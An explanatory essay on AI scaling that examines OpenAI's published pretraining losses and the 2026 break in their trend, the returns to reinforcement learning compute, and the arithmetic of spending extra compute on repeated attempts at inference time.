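In March 2026 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of scaling, based his case against it on Meta and xAI, which had both spent enormous sums on compute without producing the leading model. This is good evidence that compute alone is not enough, but weaker evidence about returns to pretraining. Scaling laws describe what well-tuned training achieves, and a company can waste a large budget on poor data or poor training. Neither company had published pretraining losses that would show whether returns had fallen or the budget had been wasted.

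Two months later, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus argued that much of the recent rapid progress at the frontier probably came from tools such as code interpreters and from harnesses, the software that runs a model and checks its work, "rather than from model scaling per se". At the time, nobody outside the AI companies could check how much the base models contributed.

### OpenAI publishes its losses

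On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published *Perplexity and Intelligence* on the OpenAI website. It charts the log-perplexity, or loss, of OpenAI's base models on code that the company took from its own codebase and kept out of the training data. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test set as a fixed snapshot, so every model is tested on the same text. Pachocki chose this test set because OpenAI now relies on it most to judge its pretraining. He left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 because they were trained on so little code that predicting it is a poor guide to their abilities.

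His essay gives three values: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for an unnamed 2026 model. Jared Kaplan, first author on the 2020 scaling laws paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, gave more in his December reply to Pachocki, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). A Chinese news report on the reply, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, lists the losses Kaplan cites for four OpenAI models and their scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many test results into one number.

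| Model | Loss | Typical probability given to the correct token | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40% | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 40% | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 41% | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% | 137 |
| Unnamed 2026 model | 0.76 | 47% | |

The third column converts the loss back into a probability by raising *e* to the power of minus the loss. This probability is a geometric average, so a few very bad guesses lower it sharply.

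The loss fell by less than 0.01 between GPT-4 in March 2023 and o3 in April 2025. It had changed little even by GPT-5.2, nearly three years after GPT-4, according to the Don't Worry About the Vase blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). The one clear exception was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had made much larger.

The models still became far more capable during those years. On the scores in the table, o1 beats GPT-4o by 15.5 points with the same loss, and o3 beats GPT-4.5 by 12 points despite a higher loss. On Epoch AI's own index, OpenAI's best score rose from 147 for o3 in April 2025 to 155 for GPT-5.2 Pro in December. Kaplan points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. The press reports of late 2024 were therefore right that OpenAI's base models were not improving, but its products kept improving.

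### The break in 2026

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, analysed OpenAI's figures two days after their release. Its analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. In this fit, the loss falls by 0.022 a year before that point and by 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes OpenAI's latest internal model, which is better than the released ones.

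The factor of seven is a rough estimate. The earlier line begins with the drop of 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. From GPT-4 to o3 the average fall was about 0.004 a year, so a fit that gave less weight to the first model would show a sharper break. The later line covers less than a year of releases. METR has since widened its estimate to between four and ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written brief on a Swedish news site.

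A faster fall in loss does not necessarily mean that AI systems have begun to speed up their own development. Pachocki attributes the 2026 drop in loss mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, though he adds that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw gives a more detailed version of the ordinary explanation and criticises METR for leaving it out. According to gw, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and its stock of chips kept growing. Once the company had fixed its training problems, it could apply the improvements and the extra chips at nearly the same time. The dates are consistent with this account. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two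 years of research coming to fruition together. The model that gw believes to be behind OpenAI's mathematical results came five or six months later. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months, so there was time for more than one increase in scale.

This account explains both the flat stretch and the steep one. Had OpenAI released a steadily improved base model every six months from 2023, its loss might have reached the same point in 2026 with no break in the trend. If so, we can learn little about diminishing returns from the flat years, because nobody can measure the return on larger training runs when a company released a model from only one. gw does not claim to have proved any of this, and calls it the "null hypothesis to beat". Pachocki's own explanation supports this account, which is a reason to prefer it until OpenAI publishes more.

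Anthropic's record also fits a problem particular to OpenAI better than it fits a general limit. According to Techkoll, METR reads the curve that Kaplan published as showing that Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. Anthropic's loss then seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than at OpenAI. Anthropic's loss was also flat for a time. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same loss, according to IT之家, although their capability scores rise from 130 to 133 to 140.

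Tools and harnesses cannot lower a base model's loss, so they do not explain the improvement in OpenAI's new measurements. But tools may still account for much of what users noticed that spring, as Marcus wrote in May.

### Could the break be an artefact?

Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's chart comes from how the company made its measurements. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but accepts that it is possible, and raises a concern about tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. OpenAI used one tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and another, with a larger vocabulary, from GPT-4o onwards, and the chart may not correct for the change.

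The correction could matter because the loss is an average per token. If the new tokenizer cut the same code into 5 per cent fewer tokens, each token would cover slightly more text and be harder to guess. A model with a loss of 0.91 under the old tokenizer would then have a loss of 0.91/0.95, or 0.96, under the new one, although it predicted the code equally well. In that case, GPT-4o's 0.904 would be a real improvement on GPT-4, even though the chart shows almost none.

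This type of error would make the flat years look flatter than they were, but it could not have produced the drop in 2026 unless OpenAI had changed its tokenizer again. Developers can avoid it by reporting loss per byte, since the number of bytes does not depend on the tokenizer.

The test set is also small, as Don't Worry About the Vase notes. Chance probably doesn't explain the fall in loss, because every model is tested on the same passages, so unusually hard passages raise every model's loss. A more serious risk is that later training data included some of the test code, or something very like it. Such a leak would affect the results more because the test set is small.

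A change in the mix of training data could have a similar effect without any leak. If OpenAI trained its 2026 models on a larger share of code, they would predict its codebase better even if they had improved much less on other text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives the share of code in the training data as an example of the unglamorous work that still produces gains. AI systems may also have written part of the codebase, and newer models may predict such code especially well. OpenAI could test these possibilities by publishing the same models' losses on books, scientific papers and older code written by people.

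When the chart appeared, all the evidence came from one company, but Microsoft soon added its own. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, reported that the company's MAI-2 Base had a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, close to that of the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI, so the losses are directly comparable. If the test set had leaked into OpenAI's training data, that would not obviously help a Microsoft model, although the two companies have worked together closely. Anthropic measured its losses on different text, so its curve can support the general direction of OpenAI's but not the size of the fall in loss.

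Tests of ability do not show the same break. In a research note on 5 December, METR wrote that neither the ECI nor its own capability index sped up when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster, as Techkoll reports. METR had expected some sign of a speedup, since better prediction should bring at least some general improvement. It tentatively suggests that models also differ in how well they use many output tokens, for example when they reason at length before answering. Progress in that skill could have raised scores through 2025 with hardly any change in loss, then slowed just as pretraining began to improve faster. METR says that it reviews such notes less thoroughly than its research reports. One would also expect this mismatch if part of the fall in loss were specific to OpenAI's code.

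### How much compute the fall represents

OpenAI's chart has dates on its horizontal axis. Raschka welcomed it as evidence that pretraining has not levelled off, but said he would love to see the same plot with training FLOP instead of dates. That version would show the returns to compute. Loss could fall seven times as fast even if those returns stayed the same or worsened, provided OpenAI increased its compute quickly enough.

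Better methods could also account for much of the fall. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public datasets and training recipes of each year from 2019 to 2025. With a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data helped as much as 12 times the compute, and better models and training techniques helped as much as 3.7 times. They compared test scores instead of losses, because a model's loss on a fixed text depends partly on how closely its training data resembles that text. The experiments used less than a millionth of GPT-4's compute, so these factors may not apply at the frontier. But Anthropic's recent models also suggest that methods matter a great deal. According to Kaplan in IT之家, most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP (under five times the usual estimate for GPT-4), and many used far less.

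Without the compute figures, one can still ask how much effective compute a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 represents, counting extra chips and better methods together. The answer depends on the irreducible loss, E, which Pachocki says is unknown for this test set. If the reducible loss shrinks as compute to the power of −0.15, roughly Chinchilla's exponent, then effective compute grew by a factor of

((0.91 − E) / (0.76 − E))^(1/0.15)

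With a floor of 0.5, for example, the reducible loss falls from 0.41 to 0.26. The ratio is 1.58, and 1.58 to the power of 6.67 is about 21.

| Assumed floor | Reducible loss, GPT-4 | Reducible loss, 2026 model | Growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 3 times |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 21 times |
| 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 310 times |

This is an illustration, not an estimate, because the exponent comes from much smaller models trained on general text, and nobody outside OpenAI knows the right one for its code. With a floor of 0.5, the corrected Chinchilla exponent of 0.178 would give 13 times instead of 21, and Porian and colleagues' exponent of 0.1 would give 95.

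The three rows differ so widely that the raw fall of 0.15 is not very informative by itself. If the 2026 model came about three and a half years after GPT-4, the rows correspond to growth in effective compute of about 1.4, 2.4 and 5.1 times a year. Only the last matches the fivefold annual growth that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates for physical training compute alone. So either the floor is high, or OpenAI's pretraining gained much less effective compute than the industry trend suggests. The second possibility fits the account in which the company spent two years failing to scale up.

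Pachocki expects future models to reach a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. If he is right about the lower figure, the floor cannot be above 0.68. In that case, with an exponent of 0.15, the fall in loss so far represents at most about a 1,100-fold increase in effective compute. He also expects the loss to fall more slowly as models approach the floor, and each small drop in loss to bring a larger gain in intelligence. A future slowdown on this chart would therefore be hard to interpret without a good estimate of the floor.

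GPT-4.5's loss was 0.034 lower than GPT-4's, which by the same formula corresponds to roughly 1.3, 1.8 or 2.5 times the effective compute for the three floors in the table. Even a floor just under 0.76, the lowest loss in the table of models, gives less than six times. If Karpathy was right that GPT-4.5 had ten times GPT-4's compute, its loss seems to have fallen less than the formula predicts, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it improved in line with scaling laws.

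But the tokenizer could explain the gap. If GPT-4's loss would have been 0.96 with the newer tokenizer, as in the earlier example, and the floor is 0.68, GPT-4.5's improvement corresponds to about ten times the compute, as the law predicts. To settle the matter, OpenAI would have to publish GPT-4.5's training compute and the loss it had forecast before training.

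## How well does reinforcement learning scale?

OpenAI's products improved between 2023 and the end of 2025 even though its base models barely did. Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, and from the longer reasoning that this training made useful. The early gains took little additional compute because developers had been using almost none for this training. It now takes a lot, and there is less evidence about how much further scaling will help than there is for pretraining. Experiments suggest that performance levels off at a ceiling for a given model and training method, and that better methods and better base models can raise that ceiling.

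### How a model learns from checked answers

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical set-up. At each training step, the model attempts 48 maths problems 16 times each. An attempt can contain about 12,000 tokens of reasoning and 2,000 of solution. A program compares the final answer with the known one and gives a reward of +1 if they match and −1 if they don't.

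The training procedure then compares each attempt with the others on the same problem. Suppose 4 of the 16 are right. The average reward is (4 − 12)/16, or −0.5, so the right attempts are 1.5 above average and the wrong ones 0.5 below. The procedure adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to these differences. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, the differences are zero, so the model learns only from problems that it solves on some attempts but not all.

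In the team's usual set-up, 64 of the 80 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) generated the text of the model's attempts, and the other 16 updated the model.

### Why developers moved compute there

The Chinese developer DeepSeek used 2.788 million GPU-hours to train its V3 model, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Post-training took 5,000 of those hours, or about 0.2 per cent. DeepSeek later used 100,000 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning on R1-Zero, a reasoning model. That was 20 times as much as V3's entire post-training, but Khatri and colleagues put it at only 3.75 per cent of R1-Zero's pretraining compute. They also report that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3.

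Ord points out in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that growth that fast is practical only from a small base. Suppose reinforcement learning starts at 1 per cent of pretraining compute and grows tenfold with each new model, while pretraining compute stays the same.

| Reinforcement learning compute (pretraining = 1) | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
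| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |

The first tenfold increase adds 9 per cent to the total, and the third multiplies it by 5.5. Ord reads a chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 as showing that the company had already reached the third row. An extra dollar had bought more in reinforcement learning than in pretraining. However, Transformer, an AI news publication, reported later in 2025 that researchers at Epoch AI thought post-training compute could not keep growing at its current rate for much more than a year.

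### The S-shaped curve

Khatri's team, mostly at Meta, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for a formula that would make reinforcement learning as predictable as pretraining. They settled on an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

in which

- R(C) is the pass rate after compute C, meaning the share of attempts that succeed on problems kept out of training;
- R₀ is the pass rate at the start;
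- A is the ceiling, the pass rate that the model would approach with unlimited compute;
- C_mid is the midpoint, the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain;
- B is the steepness, which sets how quickly the pass rate climbs around the midpoint.

The fraction in the formula gives the share of the total gain that the model has made so far.

| Compute | Share of gain, B = 1 | Share of gain, B = 2 |
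|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the midpoint | 9% | 1% |
| Half the midpoint | 33% | 20% |
| Midpoint | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the midpoint | 67% | 80% |
| Ten times the midpoint | 91% | 99% |

The team's best recipe had a steepness of about 2. At that value, doubling compute from the midpoint adds 30 per cent of the total gain, while all the compute beyond ten times the midpoint adds 1 per cent.

The team tested design choices on a model with 8 billion parameters, in runs of up to 4,000 GPU-hours. They combined the best ones into a recipe called ScaleRL and ran it for 100,000 GPU-hours. The formula, fitted to the first half of that run, predicted a ceiling of 0.645 for the pass rate, which leveled off near 0.65. For a much larger model, Llama 4 Scout, a fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours correctly predicted the curve up to 45,000.

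### What raises the ceiling

Some of the choices that raised the ceiling look like minor engineering. The chips that generate attempts and the chips that update the model round numbers slightly differently, so they compute different probabilities for the same token. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer to reduce this mismatch raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Changing the loss function, the formula that turns rewards into parameter changes, also raised it considerably. Larger batches and longer attempts (32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. Scout also had a much higher ceiling than the small model, and beat the small model's best result with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

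Other choices mainly changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling. It improved faster when the chips generating its attempts ran continuously instead of waiting for each model update. The methods for averaging the loss across attempts and rescaling the rewards also mostly affected speed.

This division is not clear-cut. When Khatri and colleagues undid ScaleRL's choices one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, the ceiling hardly moved and the differences were mostly in speed. With the other choices in place, even the more precise arithmetic made little difference to the small model, though it still helped Scout. Three repeats of the same run gave ceilings that differed by up to about 0.02, so small differences between recipes are weak evidence that one is better.

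The ceiling therefore depends on the model, the problems and the method. A plateau at 0.65 shows that a particular combination of the three has little left to gain, but not how much reinforcement learning could improve a larger model trained on new problems.

### Forecasting with the curve

The obvious alternative to the S-curve is a power law with a ceiling, A − D/C^B, which the S-curve approaches well past its midpoint. But the power law is unreliable when fitted to early results. When Khatri and colleagues fitted one to the part of their longest run between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, it predicted a ceiling of 1.0, meaning every problem solved. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the prediction to 0.74. The S-curve gave 0.645 from either starting point. The power law gave the right ceiling only when they fitted it to the late part of the run, when a forecast is of little use.

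But nobody can reliably estimate an S-curve's ceiling from a run that never gets near it, as Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They instead use a straight line, in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Such a line has no ceiling, so it must eventually predict scores that are too high.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared a straight line with an S-curve on a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. Both were fitted to the first 200 training steps, where they were often almost impossible to tell apart. Training then continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The straight line was closer for a model trained only on maths. For one trained on maths and coding, scores levelled off and the S-curve did better. Forecasts were reliable for maths and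 for average scores, but less so for coding and planning. Early results don't seem to be enough to tell which curve a new run will follow.

The best recent evidence from a large developer favours the straight line so far. In April 2026 Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) showed that the model's success on its training problems rose steadily with the logarithm of training steps, and that it improved smoothly on unseen tasks too. Meta chose which results to show, and it did not report the FLOP used or the share of training compute that went to reinforcement learning. In August it said it had "significantly scaled up training compute on coding tasks" for Muse Spark 1.2, as quoted by Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*, but it again gave no number.

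The experiments with published compute are tiny compared with the training of Grok 4, for which xAI used 200,000 GPUs, according to Ord. Ignoring differences between chips, Khatri's longest run would have occupied that cluster for half an hour.

The choice of score also affects the shape, since a pass rate, like any capped score, has to flatten. If R₀ is 0 and A is 1, the formula for the S-curve rearranges to

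R / (1 − R) = (C / C_mid)^B

so the odds of success grow as a power of compute and never flatten. Elo ratings, which chess players use, are based on the logarithm of such odds. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), on game-playing agents instead of language models, found that an Elo score rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, and the line gave reliable forecasts up to a hundredfold. A capped score can't explain a plateau at 0.65, however, since there was plenty of room above it.

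Developers most need forecasts for long agent tasks, in which a model works with tools for hours. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) fitted S-shaped curves to two sets of such tasks, but it varied how long a trained model spends on a task, not the compute used to train it. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied training compute over a 32-fold range, starting from a run with a 4-billion-parameter model. However, it fitted power laws for how best to divide the compute budget, which doesn't test the S-curve.

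### One bit per attempt

Toby Ord thinks there is a deeper reason to expect poor returns, which is that a model gets very little information from a long attempt. He sets out the argument in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pretraining, the correct next token supplies at most about 16 bits of information, and roughly 3 bits once the model predicts text well. A checked attempt supplies only a right or a wrong, however many tokens it took. If the model succeeds with probability p, the information in the result is

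H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 1 bit when p is 0.5, 0.47 bits when p is 0.9 and 0.08 bits when p is 0.99. Training a model to be highly reliable therefore yields even less information per attempt.

A reinforcement learning attempt of 10,000 tokens supplies at most 0.0001 bits of information per token, 30,000 times less than pretraining. Ord guesses that o3 used about a million tokens on the hardest software tasks it could complete half the time. At that length, reinforcement learning supplies about 3 million times less information per token than pretraining.

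He admits that these are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that a bit about whether a solution works may be more useful than many bits about the wording of a web page. His best guess is that reinforcement learning produces deep but narrow skills, with fewer of the unplanned abilities that came with each larger pretrained model. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues partly support him. Training on maths always improved performance on maths, but on many other tasks, training on the same maths problems made one model better and the other worse when applied to a Qwen model and a Gemma model.

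Much denser rewards would help. Marking a program from 0 to 10 instead of pass or fail raises the limit only from 1 bit to about 3.5, which hardly matters when the gap is in the millions. A separate right-or-wrong judgement on every 1,000 tokens would raise it to 1,000 bits for a million-token attempt. But this would require a reliable way to judge partly finished work, which is much harder than running a test at the end.

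Developers can also reuse successful attempts as training text. A second model that learns to predict them token by token gets a training signal as dense as the one in pretraining. DeepSeek did something like this when it transferred reasoning skills from its R1 models to V3, in a post-training stage that took only 5,000 GPU-hours (presumably not counting the compute used to train R1). This reduces the compute needed to spread a skill to other models, but not the compute needed to discover it. The model that wrote the attempts could already produce them, so the only new information for it is which ones succeeded.

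Ord's argument is also more about how much compute reinforcement learning needs than about how fast its returns diminish. If each attempt supplies one bit of information, doubling the number of attempts doubles the information. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) cites 2023 work by Hilton and colleagues, which found that longer tasks changed the constant in front of a reinforcement learning scaling law but not its exponent. If that holds for language models, longer tasks multiply the compute needed for every gain by some factor but don't make returns diminish faster. But developers keep moving to longer tasks, so that factor keeps growing.

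### What OpenAI's charts imply

Ord's other argument uses two charts that OpenAI published with o1, which plot scores on AIME, a maths competition, against reinforcement learning compute and inference compute. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, but Ord reads each as covering about a hundredfold increase. Over that range, the score rises from about 20 to 80 per cent with inference compute, and from about 33 to 66 per cent with reinforcement learning compute. He concludes that going from 20 to 80 per cent through reinforcement learning alone would take about 10,000 times the compute. A chart from the launch of o3 shows a rise from 26 to 88 per cent over a 10,000-fold increase in compute.

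His figure is rounded. Taken literally, the o1 chart implies about 4,300 times and the o3 chart about 7,400 times, both still far more than 100.

Ord then extends the comparison to pretraining. He counts the jump from one numbered GPT to the next as roughly 100 times the compute, and cites two estimates that inference compute would have to grow about 1,000-fold to match it. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain, so it would have to grow a millionfold. He thinks developers had already achieved a millionfold increase by October 2025 while at most doubling the cost of training. A second millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by about a million. The millionfold estimate is the weakest step in his argument because it combines ratios from different systems and tests, and a small error in each becomes a huge error in the result.

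Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that the data are thin, with few points and no numbers on the axes. It also noted that ScaleRL's curve was more than twice as steep as that of GRPO, a standard method, though at much smaller scales than o1 or o3. Doubling the steepness would cut the increase in compute needed for the same gain from 10,000-fold to 100-fold. Epoch thinks OpenAI had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning while it was a small part of its costs, and that methods and training problems have probably improved a good deal since.

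Epoch agrees that extra inference is often the more efficient way to improve on tasks a model can already do with enough effort. But reinforcement learning also lets models do some tasks that no amount of inference could solve before, and the 10,000-to-100 comparison doesn't apply to those.

Returns to compute look far better on ScaleRL's curve than in Ord's estimate. With a steepness of 2, going from 20 to 80 per cent of the total gain takes four times the compute. But that curve is for one model on one set of problems, and more compute adds almost nothing once performance nears a fixed ceiling. OpenAI's scores were still rising after a 10,000-fold increase in compute. OpenAI may have kept raising the ceiling with new problems and methods, in which case its long, gentle curve would combine many short, steep ones.

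Public comparisons between o1, o3 and GPT-5 can't separate these causes, since OpenAI may have changed the base model, the training problems, the method and the test settings all at once. OpenAI's published losses for the base models behind o1 and o3 are almost the same, so better pretraining explains little of o3's improvement over o1. Better methods may explain some of it, but that would strengthen Ord's case, because compute alone would then have contributed even less than his charts suggest.

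### What a better base model adds

On one common view, reinforcement learning mostly makes a model do reliably what it could already do occasionally. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) summarises the main evidence, which is that base models often catch up with their trained versions when both get many attempts per problem. A base model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries has a 64 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 1,024. If training only raises such odds, the base model limits which problems the trained model can solve.

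The evidence for that strong version is mixed. In most of the comparisons by Cheng and colleagues, training raised the success rate on a single attempt but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a task that the base model rarely solved, training raised the single-attempt rate from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent and the share solved at least once from 34 to 51 per cent. About 13 per cent of the trained model's solutions used a strategy that did not appear in the base model's 16 attempts at the same problem, but 16 attempts are too few to show that the base model would never have used it.

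Shen and colleagues directly measured how the base model affects reinforcement learning. They used chess because they could control all the training data. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then applied reinforcement learning on puzzles with a single best move at each step. Models with a lower pretraining loss did better after the same amount of reinforcement learning. With longer pretraining, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute also added more points. They found the same pattern in a language model with 1 billion parameters that they trained on mathematical text.

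If this holds for large models, OpenAI's 2026 base models, which have much lower loss, should gain more from the same reinforcement learning than o1 and o3 did. Ord's estimate comes from o1 and o3, so it may not apply to newer models.

It would also mean that developers should not simply move their budgets from pretraining to reinforcement learning. In the chess experiments, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 per cent of compute as the budget for the 20-million-parameter model grew. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) finds, in a simplified mathematical model, that the best share rises and then falls, and that pretraining always gets the largest share.

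## What does extra compute at the time of use buy?

Once reinforcement learning had trained models to reason at length, developers could also improve results by spending more compute on each question. This mostly helps with problems that the model already solves some of the time. Each further gain takes several times as much compute as the last, and the user pays for that compute again with every question. However, the price of reaching a given score has been falling roughly five- to tenfold a year, so a result that is expensive when a model is released can soon become cheap.

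### Ways to spend it

The simplest way to apply extra compute at the time of use is to let the model write a longer chain of reasoning before it answers. A chain ten times as long takes at least ten times the compute. The model can build on its earlier steps and correct mistakes, but it has to write the tokens one after another, so the user waits longer.

A developer can instead run the model many times on the same problem and pick one of the answers. If a program can check answers, the developer keeps one that passes. Otherwise, the developer may choose the most common answer (a majority vote) or the one another model scores highest. The attempts can run at the same time, so this takes more chips but little extra time.

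Several copies of a model can also work as a team of agents, each doing part of a larger job. This is especially efficient when each part can be checked separately. Suppose a job has ten parts and an agent has a 90 per cent chance of getting each one right. A single run then has only a 35 per cent chance of getting the whole job right, because 0.9¹⁰ is 0.35. Repeating the whole job until a checker accepts it, up to three times, raises the success rate to 72 per cent and roughly doubles the average compute. Checking each part and redoing only the failures, with the same limit of three tries, raises the success rate to 99 per cent and uses 11 per cent more compute than a single run, plus the compute used for checking. Few real jobs divide so neatly, and agents also use tokens to share what they have done.

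Developers can combine these methods. *CodeMonkeys* (2025), a system for software engineering, varied both the number of parallel attempts and the number of rounds of work within each. With DeepSeek-V3 as the model, the share of problems that at least one attempt solved kept rising as the budget grew.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

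1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 5 per cent chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success is 40 per cent with ten attempts, 92 per cent with 50 and 99.4 per cent with 100. For a single problem, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts, which is much faster than a power law.

Scores on a whole test rise more slowly than the formula predicts from the average p, because p differs from problem to problem. A model that lacks a necessary fact or misreads the question tends to fail in the same way every time. After ten failures on a problem, the eleventh attempt will probably fail too, whereas using the average p in the formula assumes that the attempts are independent.

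Suppose a model has a 50 per cent chance per attempt of solving each problem in half of a test, a 5 per cent chance on another 30 per cent of the problems, and a 0.1 per cent chance on the rest. Its average success rate per attempt is 27 per cent.

| Attempts per problem | Share solved at least once | Share if every problem were equally hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 27% |
| 10 | 62% | 95% |
| 100 | 82% | over 99.9% |
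| 1,000 | 93% | over 99.9% |

The first tenfold increase in compute adds 36 points, the second adds 20 and the third adds 11. By then, almost all the remaining failures are on the hardest fifth of the problems.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, proved a general version of this. If p is the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, and the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), then the share of a test left unsolved after k attempts shrinks roughly as k^(−b). A smaller b means that the test contains more problems with almost no chance of being solved, so each extra attempt helps less. They also checked each of 128 maths problems and found that the failure rate did fall exponentially on every one.

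The best-known experiment on repeated attempts, *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), gave models up to 10,000 attempts per problem and measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solved. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real issues from software projects on GitHub, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9 per cent with one attempt and 56 per cent with 250. The best system at the time solved 43 per cent with one attempt. Repetition could also save money. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6 per cent for $10.80 in total, while a single attempt per issue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7 per cent for $51.

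However, repeated attempts don't help a model that has practically no chance of success. On a set of competitive programming problems, Google's small Gemma-2B model solved 0.02 per cent with one attempt and 7.1 per cent with 10,000. The Pythia models, which had probably seen less code in training, solved none even with 10,000 attempts.

These models are long outdated, but their results show how slowly coverage can grow on a hard task. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) reanalysed the SWE-bench Lite runs and found that the unsolved share fell as k^(−0.12), where k is the number of attempts. At that rate, making ten times as many attempts cuts the unsolved share by 24 per cent, and halving it takes about 320 times as many.

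### Why a checker matters

Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one attempt is correct, but a user needs to know which attempt that is. On a set of maths problems, Brown and colleagues found that a hundredfold increase in compute, from 100 attempts to 10,000, raised a small Llama model's coverage from 82.9 to 98.4 per cent. When a majority vote or a reward model had to choose the answer, the best result rose only from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent over the same range. A majority vote picks the most common answer, so it misses correct answers that are rare.

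Even an automatic check may accept too many wrong answers. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) examines checkers that pass some wrong answers, as unit tests and model judges do. Suppose 1 per cent of attempts are right, and a checker accepts all of those along with 5 per cent of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, it accepts 100 right answers and 495 wrong ones, so only about 17 per cent of the accepted answers are right. Making more attempts doesn't improve that share.

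Checkers can also reject good answers. Brown's team found that 11.3 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had tests that gave inconsistent results when rerun on the same code. In the competitive programming set, solutions listed as correct failed the tests on 35 of the 122 problems the team examined. Repeated attempts work best for formal mathematics, where a proof checker can verify every step.

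### Reading a straight line

In OpenAI's o1 chart, scores rise in a nearly straight line with inference compute on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step to the right multiplies the compute by the same factor. Such a line has the form

score = a + b · log₁₀(C)

where C is compute, a is a constant and b is the number of points gained from each tenfold increase.

Ord reads the chart as showing a gain of 60 points for a hundredfold increase in compute, so b is about 30 points per tenfold increase. Each additional ten points therefore takes 10^(10/30), or 2.15, times the compute. If a score of 20 per cent costs $1 a question, 30 per cent costs $2.15, 70 per cent costs $46 and 80 per cent costs $100. Going from 20 to 30 per cent thus adds $1.15 a question, while going from 70 to 80 per cent adds $54.

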